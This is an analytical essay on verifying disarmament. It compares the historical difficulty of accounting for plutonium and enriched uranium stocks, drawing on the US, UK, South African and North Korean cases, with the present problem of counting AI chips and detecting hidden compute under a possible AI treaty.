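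The accounting problem cannot explain why Washington hesitated over troop cuts. It had other reasons to hesitate, such as its alliance commitments and its plans for Germany, and it did not finish its policy review until November 1956.

The Americans were more responsive on partial nuclear measures. In January 1956 Stassen told the Council that it would be better to have no agreement at all unless the Soviet Union opened up, according to the State Department record. The condition was demanding, but Moscow could meet it, at least in principle. In April 1957 Stassen reported that the Soviets "seemed to be ready for more inspection than heretofore", according to the Office of the Historian, though they were unsure what it might do to their own system. Within weeks Eisenhower approved a temporary suspension of tests, which Stassen had ruled out the year before. Eisenhower still tied it to a cutoff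 that Moscow was likely to refuse, but a government with pure Deadlock preferences would have had no reason to move at all.

Moscow did not do much better on the same test, since Molotov had ignored Eisenhower's offer to accept the Soviet control posts along with aerial inspection.

### A true doubt and the reason for a decision

The accounting problem could be entirely real without being the reason for what Washington did, because officials could have used it to justify a choice they had already made. To find out whether it was the reason, one has to ask what they would have done without it.

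If a physicist had found a way in the summer of 1955 to measure all past production to the gram, the Joint Chiefs would still have distrusted Moscow, and the Defense Department would still have wanted nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet army. Stassen would have lost the first assumption of his report, but by December he had another reason to stop at a freeze. The State Department had wanted to hold out some hope of elimination even without such a method, and would probably have argued for keeping that hope. Eisenhower might have gone either way. The government as a whole might well have kept sponsoring the March plan, but would have been much less likely to carry it out.

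On this evidence, the doubt was genuine and was enough by itself to justify refusing the last stage of the plan, in which every state would give up its bombs. Most of the officials involved would have refused anyway for other reasons. The doubt was useful inside the government because people who agreed on little else could accept it. The Defense Department took it as an argument against any agreement it was likely to get, and Stassen took it as an argument for a freeze. "Pretext" is a fair word for the reason the Americans gave for suspending their offer of troop ceilings. They said they needed to study inspection, but they had been offering the ceilings for months without such a study.

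How much was lost as a result depends on what Moscow would have accepted, and the Western governments did not try to find out. Bloomfield and colleagues stress that after 10 May 1955 these governments explored neither the possibilities in the Soviet offer nor its ambiguities. Their delegates could have asked who would decide which factories were open to inspectors, or whether the control organ could delay a stage if it was dissatisfied. At Geneva, the Western leaders' only reply to Bulganin's revised version was that fixed control posts were not enough to prevent a surprise attack. Khrushchev might have refused every reasonable compromise, and Bloomfield and colleagues write that "we shall never know for sure". The questions would have been easy to ask, but if Moscow had given satisfactory answers, the United States would have had to say in public whether it still wanted to abolish nuclear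 weapons.

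## What later attempts to count past production have shown

When American officials said in 1955 that nobody could fully account for past production of nuclear material, they were making an engineering judgment. No government had published a full account of its own material, and no inspectors had checked one. Since the 1990s, the United States and Britain have published such accounts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tried to work out what material South Africa and North Korea produced.

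### The American plutonium account

In 1996 the U.S. Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons plants, published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*. Its staff had gone through paper records from the early 1940s onwards and electronic ones from the late 1960s. By their figures, the United States had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium by September 1994. It had used 3.4 tonnes in tests and in the war, discarded 3.4 tonnes as waste, and lost 2.4 tonnes to reactors, radioactive decay and transfers. After a small adjustment for secret transactions and rounding, the government should have had 102.3 tonnes, but it had 99.5. This inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes was 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium made or acquired.

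At 5 kilograms a weapon, 2.8 tonnes is enough for 560 weapons, though the gap does not mean that anyone hid 560 bombs. The department blamed the gap on plutonium stuck in equipment, poor measurements of waste, unmeasured spills and record-keeping errors. The plants that handled the most plutonium also had the largest differences, as one would expect if the cause was measurement and not theft. About 68 per cent of the gap arose before the late 1960s, when instruments were cruder. But the plants also made much of the plutonium in those years, so that share alone does not prove that the early accounts were worse.

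Sixteen years later, the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) revised the figures. The inventory difference had fallen to 2.4 tonnes, because workers closing the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado and clearing buildings at Hanford in Washington State had recovered 0.4 tonnes. The department had also re-estimated the plutonium in waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho between 1954 and 1970, raising the total from the 332.5 kilograms in the original records to 1,101.2 kilograms. For 1955 the figure rose from half a kilogram to eight. Counting the extra 769 kilograms as waste instead of missing material would reduce the national difference to about 1.6 tonnes, enough for some 330 weapons.

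Years of work had therefore explained about two-fifths of the gap. But the department was checking its own records. A foreign inspector would also have to decide whether the production total was right and whether the waste and the tests had really consumed as much as the Americans said, and nobody can now weigh the plutonium that went into a thousand test explosions. In *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011), Robert Alvarez estimated that about 4 tonnes of plutonium had gone into waste at Hanford, roughly twice the department's figure. Malte Göttsche, a physicist who works on disarmament verification, points out in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (2024) that a government that wants to keep plutonium can report its production honestly and exaggerate its losses.

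### Highly enriched uranium

The U.S. Department of Energy finished a companion account of its uranium, *Highly Enriched Uranium*, in 2001 but released it only in 2006, after five years of petitions under the Freedom of Information Act. *Highly Enriched Uranium* puts American production at 1,045.4 tonnes and the government's remaining stock in September 1996 at 740.7 tonnes. The department had put total production at 994 tonnes in 1994, so the new figure was about 5 per cent higher. The total is also hard to use because the plants fed 194.6 tonnes of finished uranium back in to enrich it further or dilute it, and the accountants had to subtract this amount to avoid counting it twice.

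The inventory difference was 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, half of it at government sites and half at private companies. At the IAEA's working figure of 25 kilograms per weapon, that is enough for 128 weapons. This is a net figure, so the total error was larger, because surpluses at some sites offset shortages at others. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee was short by 1,017 kilograms, while the Savannah River plant in South Carolina had 422 kilograms more than recorded. A private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, was short by 345 kilograms. Some American officials suspected that part of this had gone to Israel, but investigators never determined whether it had.

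The U.S. Department of Energy also left out of the 3.2 tonnes any differences inside the cascades, the long chains of stages that enriched the uranium, although these were the most important place to look. At any moment a cascade held uranium at every enrichment level from waste to weapons grade, and the accountants had no practical way to tell how much of an error belonged to the highly enriched part.

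### The British accounts

Britain's plutonium records were wrong in the other direction, showing less than the country actually had. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000) covers the site that makes British warheads. Aldermaston had received 16.83 tonnes of plutonium by March 1999 and sent away 13.61, which should have left 3.22 tonnes, but it had 3.51.

A surplus can be more worrying than a shortage. If Britain had agreed to disarm and handed over the 3.22 tonnes of plutonium in its records, its books would have balanced, but it would still have had enough left for 58 bombs.

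The UK Ministry of Defence examined only what went in and out of Aldermaston, not what the reactors had made. The original transfer documents from Sellafield, the main source of the plutonium, no longer existed for the early years, so the reviewers relied on annual accounts. They could not tell which site had sent 0.37 tonnes of the material. The ministry concluded in *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme* that no state with such a history could account for its material "with absolute accuracy and without possibility of error or doubt". The American delegation told the Subcommittee nearly the same thing in 1955. The ministry still thought the exercise worthwhile, because it showed good faith and let others see whether the declared stock was consistent with declared production.

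A second British review, the Ministry of Defence's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006), faced similar problems. According to Göttsche, many early records were gone, and some surviving ones gave a number without a unit of mass.

The table converts the published differences into weapons, at 5 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each:

| Account | Total covered | Difference between books and measurement | Weapons |
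|---|---|---|---|
| American plutonium, to 1994 | 111.4 t | 2.8 t missing (2.5%) | 560 |
| American plutonium, to 2009 | 111.7 t | 2.4 t missing (2.1%) | 480 |
| American highly enriched uranium, to 1996 | 1,045.4 t | 3.2 t of uranium-235 missing (about 0.5% of the uranium-235 in stock) | 128 |
| British plutonium, to 1999 | 16.8 t | 0.29 t too much (1.7%) | 58 |

Present-day accounts are far more accurate. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25*, Sellafield's recorded and measured plutonium differed by 1.1 kilograms that year. The comparison makes modern methods look slightly better than they are, since most of Sellafield's plutonium is now in storage. But it gives an idea of the accuracy inspectors could expect under a cutoff.

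### Estimating plutonium from a reactor's graphite

All these figures depend on records. Nuclear archaeology, the physical check that Fetter proposed, works best on reactors that use graphite to slow their neutrons, because the graphite blocks stay in place for the reactor's whole life while operators replace the fuel many times.

The graphite contains traces of other elements, including calcium. When an atom of calcium-40 absorbs a neutron, it becomes calcium-41, which has a half-life of about 100,000 years and barely exists in nature. Almost every atom of it in the graphite therefore came from the reactor and is still there. The share of calcium that has changed is approximately

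f = σΦ

Here Φ is the fluence, the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and σ is the cross-section, a measure of how readily an atom absorbs a neutron. For calcium-40, σ is about 4.1 × 10⁻²⁵ square centimetres. A production reactor that has run for 40 years has a fluence of roughly 10²², so about one calcium atom in 250 will have changed. After a single load of fuel, it would be about one in 25,000. Laboratories can measure much smaller fractions. The inspector measures the fraction f and divides it by σ to get the fluence at that spot.

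Neutrons are denser in some parts of a reactor than in others, so Fetter wanted samples from several dozen points. A computer model of the core then uses the fluence at those points to calculate how many neutrons the uranium absorbed, and from that how much plutonium the reactor made. Carbon-14 is a poor measure of fluence, even in a block of carbon, because nitrogen also produces it. Eight parts per million of nitrogen produce as much carbon-14 as the carbon does, and the amount of nitrogen changes while the reactor runs.

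Most of the 10 per cent error that Fetter expected would come from uncertainty about the reactor's design and history, because the measurements could be accurate to within a few per cent. For a reactor that made 5 tonnes, 10 per cent is 500 kilograms, enough for 100 weapons. As a percentage, the error is about four times as large as the gap in the American plutonium accounts. Graphite sampling would therefore do little to reduce an honest state's inventory difference. It could show that a government had left a fifth of its production out of its accounts, but not a fiftieth.

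According to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013), inspectors can determine a reactor's total output from the graphite alone. Göttsche warns that the error may be large unless they also know how the reactor ran. Both can be right, since inspectors without operating records would still get an estimate, but a less precise one.

There have been few field trials. In 1994 Britain let American scientists measure samples from a reactor at the Trawsfynydd power station in Wales. The United States held a joint exercise with Canada in 2021, and in 2022 American and British teams practised cutting samples out of another closed British reactor. All three trials were between close allies, and each British one covered only one reactor. Göttsche found no sign that any state had used nuclear archaeology to check its whole production history, and he expected the methods to need at least another decade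 of work.

He has also used a simulation to test whether inspectors could learn more from the liquid waste left after plutonium separation. In it, a state had declared one production run from ten years earlier and concealed another from thirty years earlier, and the waste from both was mixed in a single tank. A computer tried 40,000 combinations of age, fuel use and proportion to find those that would produce the measured amounts of five isotopes, and it identified both runs correctly. Treating the declared run as known reduced the uncertainty about the hidden one by 30 to 50 per cent, so an incomplete declaration can help inspectors find what it leaves out. But the simulation assumed that inspectors knew the reactor's design and had only two runs to separate, whereas the American and Soviet plants ran for decades.

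### Why enrichment plants are harder

An enrichment plant has no chain reaction, so its pipes do not accumulate neutron-made isotopes as a reactor's parts do. Fetter instead looked for evidence in the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Natural uranium contains a little uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235, so the plant removes it from the tails even faster. The more stages the plant uses, the less uranium-234 remains in the tails. He calculated that tails from making reactor fuel contain about 7.2 parts per million of uranium-234, and tails from making weapons uranium about 6.4.

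This difference of roughly 11 per cent is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because the uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent. Inspectors would therefore need to know where the ore came from. The large American plants also withdrew several products at once, which gives intermediate values that fit more than one production history.

The tails also have to be available. Fetter calculated that hiding a tenth of American weapons uranium production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of tails. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) describes hiding waste containers as "trivially easy". The two assessments differ mostly because they concern different amounts of material, since the tails from enriching uranium for twenty bombs would fill only about ten tanks.

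Two American national laboratories looked for a better method in 1993 and found nothing reliable. After 2013 another laboratory proposed six schemes based on corrosion inside the equipment. Connick and colleagues consider these schemes too delicate and too sensitive to temperature and moisture.

The team's own idea is to test a plant's gaskets, which in many centrifuge plants are made of PTFE (Teflon), a plastic. Uranium gas emits alpha particles, which penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and break its long molecules. When a technician melts a sliver and lets it cool, damaged PTFE releases more heat as it crystallises than undamaged PTFE, which released 18.9 joules per gram. The team expected 20.5 joules per gram from a plant that had made reactor fuel and 27.3 from one that had made weapons uranium, and estimated that the test could detect the production of enough uranium for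 one bomb.

One gasket would not be enough to tell whether a plant had made weapons uranium, because about 280 times as much reactor fuel would do the same damage. A second gasket from another part of the plant could help distinguish the two. But the team had damaged their samples with a particle accelerator and had not yet tested gaskets from a working plant. Most existing weapons uranium came from gaseous diffusion plants, which ran at higher pressure than centrifuges. Connick and colleagues think the method might extend to diffusion plants, but the United States finished demolishing the diffusion buildings at Oak Ridge in 2016.

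### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had made six uranium bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided in 1989 to end the programme. Workers took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed many of the design documents. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA that autumn. It did not mention the bombs until de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993, so inspectors spent more than a year checking the material without official confirmation that any of it had been in weapons.

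The government opened its plants and gave the agency thousands of pages of operating records. Inspectors used these to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the country should have, and compared the result with what it had declared. They also saw records of the uranium parts in each bomb, which helped them confirm that there had been no other bombs.

The tails, the waste from enrichment, caused the most difficulty. An enrichment plant produces far more waste than product, so a small error in measuring the waste leads to a large error in estimating the product. If a plant has left 1,000 tonnes of tails and nobody knows whether they contain 0.30 or 0.31 per cent uranium-235, 100 kilograms of it could have gone into either the waste or bombs. South African experts calculated that their uncertainty about the tails was equivalent to 526 kilograms of uranium-235 in the product. The country's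 bombs were crude and used about 55 kilograms of enriched uranium each, so this was enough for about ten bombs, more than South Africa had built.

The actual gap was much smaller. According to the South Africans, the expected and measured stocks differed by less than a fifth of that amount, or about two bombs' worth. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declaration was consistent with the plant's history, although it could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more. The American physicist Thomas Cochran suggested remeasuring the tails, the waste from enrichment, more accurately. This took several years, after which inspectors stated that they had accounted for all the highly enriched uranium.

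South Africa is the best evidence that people can shrink the accounting error after production has ended, but conditions there were unusually good. The country had one small weapons programme, the waste was still there, the people who had run the plant were alive, and the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

### North Korea

North Korea made its first declaration to the IAEA in 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained 84 grams from damaged fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor. It showed the plutonium to the inspectors, who also took samples of the waste.

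The share of plutonium-240 in plutonium grows the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. The declared plutonium contained 2.4 per cent plutonium-240, while traces left in the waste contained about 2.25 per cent. If both had come from the same fuel, the figures should have matched. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), the samples indicated three separation runs instead of one.

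The agency concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of plutonium it had not declared, but the agency could not say how many. A complete load of fuel from the reactor could have yielded about 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb or perhaps two. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it thought the country was keeping waste. North Korea refused, and the next month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

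The inspectors had used a few samples and a difference of 0.15 percentage points to show that the declaration was false. They would have needed more waste, the reactor's real history and permission to keep looking to measure the missing plutonium. Scientists have since studied whether a neutrino detector could find such waste through walls and soil. A one-tonne detector 25 metres away would need a year or two to find the waste from a full load of fuel. At 100 metres, the search would take between 50 and 200 years or require a much larger detector.

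North Korea's programme is still small enough for accounting to set useful limits. Göttsche starts from a rough estimate of 35 kilograms of plutonium and 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and supposes that inspectors could be wrong by 10 per cent on the plutonium and 20 per cent on the uranium. The combined uncertainty would be enough material for about seven warheads.

### World stocks

Pavel Podvig and Ryan Snyder, whose work Göttsche cites, estimated that the world had about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 530 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2019. About 15 per cent of the uranium and 7 per cent of the plutonium were in weapons. Another 749 tonnes of the uranium were in military stocks available for weapons, enough for roughly 30,000. Inspectors who counted every warhead correctly would still have to account for this much larger reserve.

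Connick and colleagues report that the International Panel on Fissile Materials puts the uncertainty about past uranium production at plus or minus 120 tonnes, enough for about 5,000 weapons. Most of the uncertainty concerns Russia. Only the United States and Britain have published accounts of their military stocks that include production histories, so outsiders have to estimate production in every other nuclear-armed state from limited information. Inspectors with full access to Russian plants and records could presumably reduce the uncertainty to much less than 120 tonnes, but nobody knows how good the Russian records are.

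### Whether inspectors could confirm that a large arsenal was gone

The American plutonium accounts had a gap of 2.5 per cent, half the error assumed in earlier calculations, and this measured figure can be used to test the 1955 judgment. With an error of 2.5 per cent, the United States could have hidden about 60 of its 2,422 weapons in 1955. A government that would tolerate no more than 20 hidden weapons would have lost the ability to check American disarmament in 1952, instead of 1951 as the earlier calculations implied. One that would tolerate 100 would have kept that ability until early 1957. The American delegation's judgment was therefore right by the stricter standard and slightly early by the looser one. An outside inspector's error would probably have exceeded 2.5 per cent, which supports the delegation's judgment.

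The amounts of material have since grown so much that even a small percentage error can equal many weapons' worth. The gap in the American plutonium account, even after the correction for Rocky Flats waste, is enough for hundreds of weapons. Göttsche expects that once the United States has cut its arsenal to a few hundred weapons, the uncertainty about its material may be as large as the arsenal.

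Others believe that cooperation, time and human sources can make up for this. The South African case supports their view, as does the plutonium that workers found at Rocky Flats. But evidence also disappears over time. Britain lost documents, and the Oak Ridge buildings are gone. At the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, surveyors were still finding plutonium in new places around 2012, in some cases enough for a weapon.

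Whistleblowers can reveal what no instrument would detect. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona plant, gave a British newspaper photographs and production figures that led outside experts to sharply raise their estimates of Israel's arsenal. He spent 18 years in prison for it. An insider may well know that a secret plant exists, but it is less likely that anyone alive remembers whether 50 kilograms left a Soviet plant in 1958. If no one comes forward, inspectors cannot take that as proof that nothing was hidden.

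A government that is hiding nothing may also be unable to prove it. Iraq destroyed chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. In 2003 the American and British governments treated the gaps in its accounts as signs of hidden stocks, but searchers found none after the invasion. Göttsche thinks other states can accept some uncertainty if the government explains the reasons for it and helps resolve inconsistencies. That worked for South Africa, whose neighbours had little to fear from two missing bombs. It would be harder between the United States and Russia, where the missing amount could destroy either country.

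One recent proposal, deferred verification, would postpone the hardest inspections. Each state would declare all its fissile material and put part of it, including everything in weapons, into a closed sector. Inspectors could not enter the sector and would measure material only as it came out. The sector would eventually be emptied without revealing weapon designs. But to establish that the first declaration was complete, inspectors would still need the same production history that negotiators could not verify in 1955.

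On this evidence, inspectors can account for a small programme to within a few bombs if its government helps them. No demonstrated method comes close to accounting for the American and Russian arsenals as precisely as most governments would want if nuclear weapons were abolished. The error could fall further, but unless it fell by a factor of ten or more, hundreds of weapons could still be hidden.

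Washington and Moscow worked around the problem by limiting what they could count. They agreed to limit launchers in 1972. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles required them to destroy the missiles but let each side keep the nuclear material from the warheads. New START, signed in 2010, let inspectors check how many warheads were on a deployed missile but did not limit those in storage. It expired in February 2026. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force, and the number of weapons is rising again.

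## Whether the world's AI chips can still be counted

Inspectors can never recover the meter readings that the plutonium plants of the 1940s failed to keep. But manufacturers sold most of the world's AI chips after 2023, for tens of thousands of dollars each, and presumably still have the invoices. A government that counted chips to check a limit on AI would therefore start with better records than the American auditors had for Hanford. However, the stock of chips is growing more than twice as fast as the American arsenal did in the early 1950s.

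### What the chips are and who makes them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train it by having computers repeatedly adjust the weights while processing text, images or other data. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so developers use specialised chips that do thousands of multiplications at once, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend.

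TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it. The rest of the supply chain is also concentrated in a few firms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that two or three firms dominate the fast memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

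This makes compute, the processing capacity that the chips supply, the nearest counterpart in AI to fissile material. Training a leading model also takes data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a disk, but not the thousands of chips that a leading model needs.

Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects that can be numbered and checked against a list. Plutonium has to be measured, and some of it gets stuck in a plant's pipes. If a million chips are missing, measurement error is unlikely to be the cause, and inspectors have to find out who received them.

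### The world stock and the error in it

Newer chips are much faster than older ones, so researchers count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do as many simple calculations per second. By this measure, a recent Google TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, the researchers divide the company's reported AI chip revenue among its chip models, then divide each model's share by its estimated price, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. They compare the result with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips.

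Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China.

According to Epoch AI, the compute that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it doubles every nine months. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Halving the accounting error would then gain inspectors nine months, compared with about 20 months for the American nuclear stockpile of the early 1950s.

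In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category of other owners. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that this had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that manufacturers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, so a chip may be put into use months later and somewhere else. The estimates also undercount chips because they leave out unsold inventory and some smaller chip designers.

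Outsiders working from public documents made these errors. Inspectors who could read Nvidia's and TSMC's sales ledgers would probably count the total number of chips to well within 5 per cent, but they would have more trouble locating them.

### How many chips China has

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and the foreign cloud computing that Chinese firms rent, and arrives at about 2.7 million. ChinaTalk reports that a colleague of the author, who had not seen that number, estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need for their work and got 2.8 million. The agreement between the last two estimates is encouraging, although the colleague admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

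Smuggling accounts for most of the uncertainty. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but selling them inside China is legal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Legal imports and Chinese production came to about 1.2 million. China's total could therefore be between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million.

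The researchers reached the estimate in two ways. They first added up all public allegations of chip diversion, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and unnoticed cases. They guessed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000. They then multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by how much each might sell, which gave 700,000. Both methods depend on guesses about what reporters and prosecutors have missed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a claimed stock equal to about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were probably unreliable.

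The second-largest known case closely resembles an inventory difference at a plutonium plant. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. In the largest case, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China.

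Customs records show a similar gap. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Newer cases suggest that chip smuggling continues. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 of the company's B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). That autumn American authorities arrested the owner of a California company, accusing him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). In November 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after learning that they were diverting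 chips (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

### What export rules cover

American export rules have changed direction several times. In April 2025 Washington required a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then limited imports of the chip. Washington later moved towards allowing sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia has made 250,000 H200s for the Chinese market. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

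The newest measure covers five countries that smugglers use as stopovers. The Commerce Department said that shipments of advanced chips to these countries would need licences, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (1 December 2026). The exception may matter because a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

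Export rules mostly govern where chips go, and less so who uses them. When Epoch AI reviewed the rules in April 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent time on restricted chips in a foreign data centre if it was not on a sanctions list and did not use them for a forbidden purpose. Even a complete list of chip locations would not show that such a company was using them.

Some American legislators want the chips to report their location, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act for this purpose in May 2025. Scher and colleagues are sceptical that software alone could do it. Chips already in use would need an update, which an owner could decline to install, and they doubt that the security features on current chips would withstand a determined government.

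### What a missing million could do

If inspectors lost track of 5 per cent of the 2025 stock, one million H100-equivalents would be missing. That is as large as the error Epoch AI corrected in April and within the range of estimates for smuggling into China.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so each chip does roughly

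10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²² calculations a year

and a million of them do 1.25 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI and one of the largest training runs with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The missing chips could repeat it 25 times in a year, or once in about two weeks.

The formula for hidden weapons, H = eS/m, can also be used for hidden training runs if m is the number of chips that could train such a model in a year, about 40,000. With an error of 5 per cent and a stock of 20 million chips, 25 runs a year could be hidden. If the parties to a treaty would not tolerate even one hidden run of this size a year, the stock would have had to stay below 800,000 chips.

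The owner could also use the chips to run models. At the end of 2025, Meta's main AI laboratory used about a million H100-equivalents for all its work, and xAI used about 615,000, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A model that uses 100 billion weights to produce each fragment of a word needs about 200 billion calculations per fragment. Running at only 10 per cent of their peak speed, a million H100-equivalents could produce roughly 500 million fragments a second, enough for about 10 million copies of the model to work at once at 50 fragments a second each.

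As with plutonium, these numbers are upper bounds, reached only if one owner has all the missing chips and can use them together. The chips smuggled into China went to many buyers, and much of any gap would be broken hardware and clerical errors.

### How chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while AI chips are useful for a few years. The stock of chips is also growing so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of it even if no chip ever failed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Gaps in the plutonium records for 1951 therefore still matter, but an inspector with no records of the chips sold in 2021 would miss very little.

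But the hidden chips do not have to keep up with the world's total to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues stress that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and better algorithms make each one more useful. They cite an estimate that the calculations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by a factor of three every year. The table follows a hidden million on the assumption that a tenth of the chips fail each year and the world stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year:

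| Years after the end of 2025 | Hidden chips still working | Share of the world stock | Worth, in chips running 2025 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1 million |
| 1 | 900,000 | 1.8% | 2.7 million |
| 2 | 810,000 | 0.6% | 7.3 million |
| 3 | 730,000 | 0.2% | 20 million |

After three years the surviving chips could do as much as all the world's chips could in 2025, though they would be a negligible share of the total. That shrinking share should reassure governments that fear a rival will get ahead, but the last column is the one that matters if they have agreed that nobody may build a model above a fixed level of ability. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but they never cut the amount they needed by a factor of three every year. The growth in the last column would slow if an agreement stopped research on algorithms, or if the owner of the hidden chips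 could not get the results.

Large numbers of AI chips are easier for inspectors to find than bombs in a bunker because the chips use so much electricity. OpenAI reported using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, a million would need about 1.1 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. The power lines, substations and cooling equipment of a site that size are visible in satellite images. Researchers have used such images and building permits to find 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more.

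A state could hide chips from checks on power use in two ways. It could leave them in crates, where they would use no power, though it would need a large data centre ready before it could use them. It could also spread them across many sites. With a thousand chips at each of a thousand sites, each site would need about 1.1 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories.

Spreading chips across distant buildings makes it harder to train a model on them, because they have to exchange huge amounts of data. Plutonium doesn't have this problem, since a weapons plant can combine metal from any number of bunkers into one bomb. If inspectors could find every site with more than 1,000 chips, and smaller sites could not work together, no hidden site could train anything larger than a fortieth of Grok 4 in a year. Finding the big sites would then matter more than getting the world total right. This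 protection would fail if somebody worked out how to train large models over ordinary internet connections. It also does little against the 10 million running copies, which can be in different places.

New chips should be fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. The main exception is China, where outsiders have little access to the plants, but its production is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is memory, but Epoch AI estimates that even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A cutoff on new chips would therefore be easier to verify than a count of existing ones, as was true of fissile material.

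### A draft treaty for counting chips

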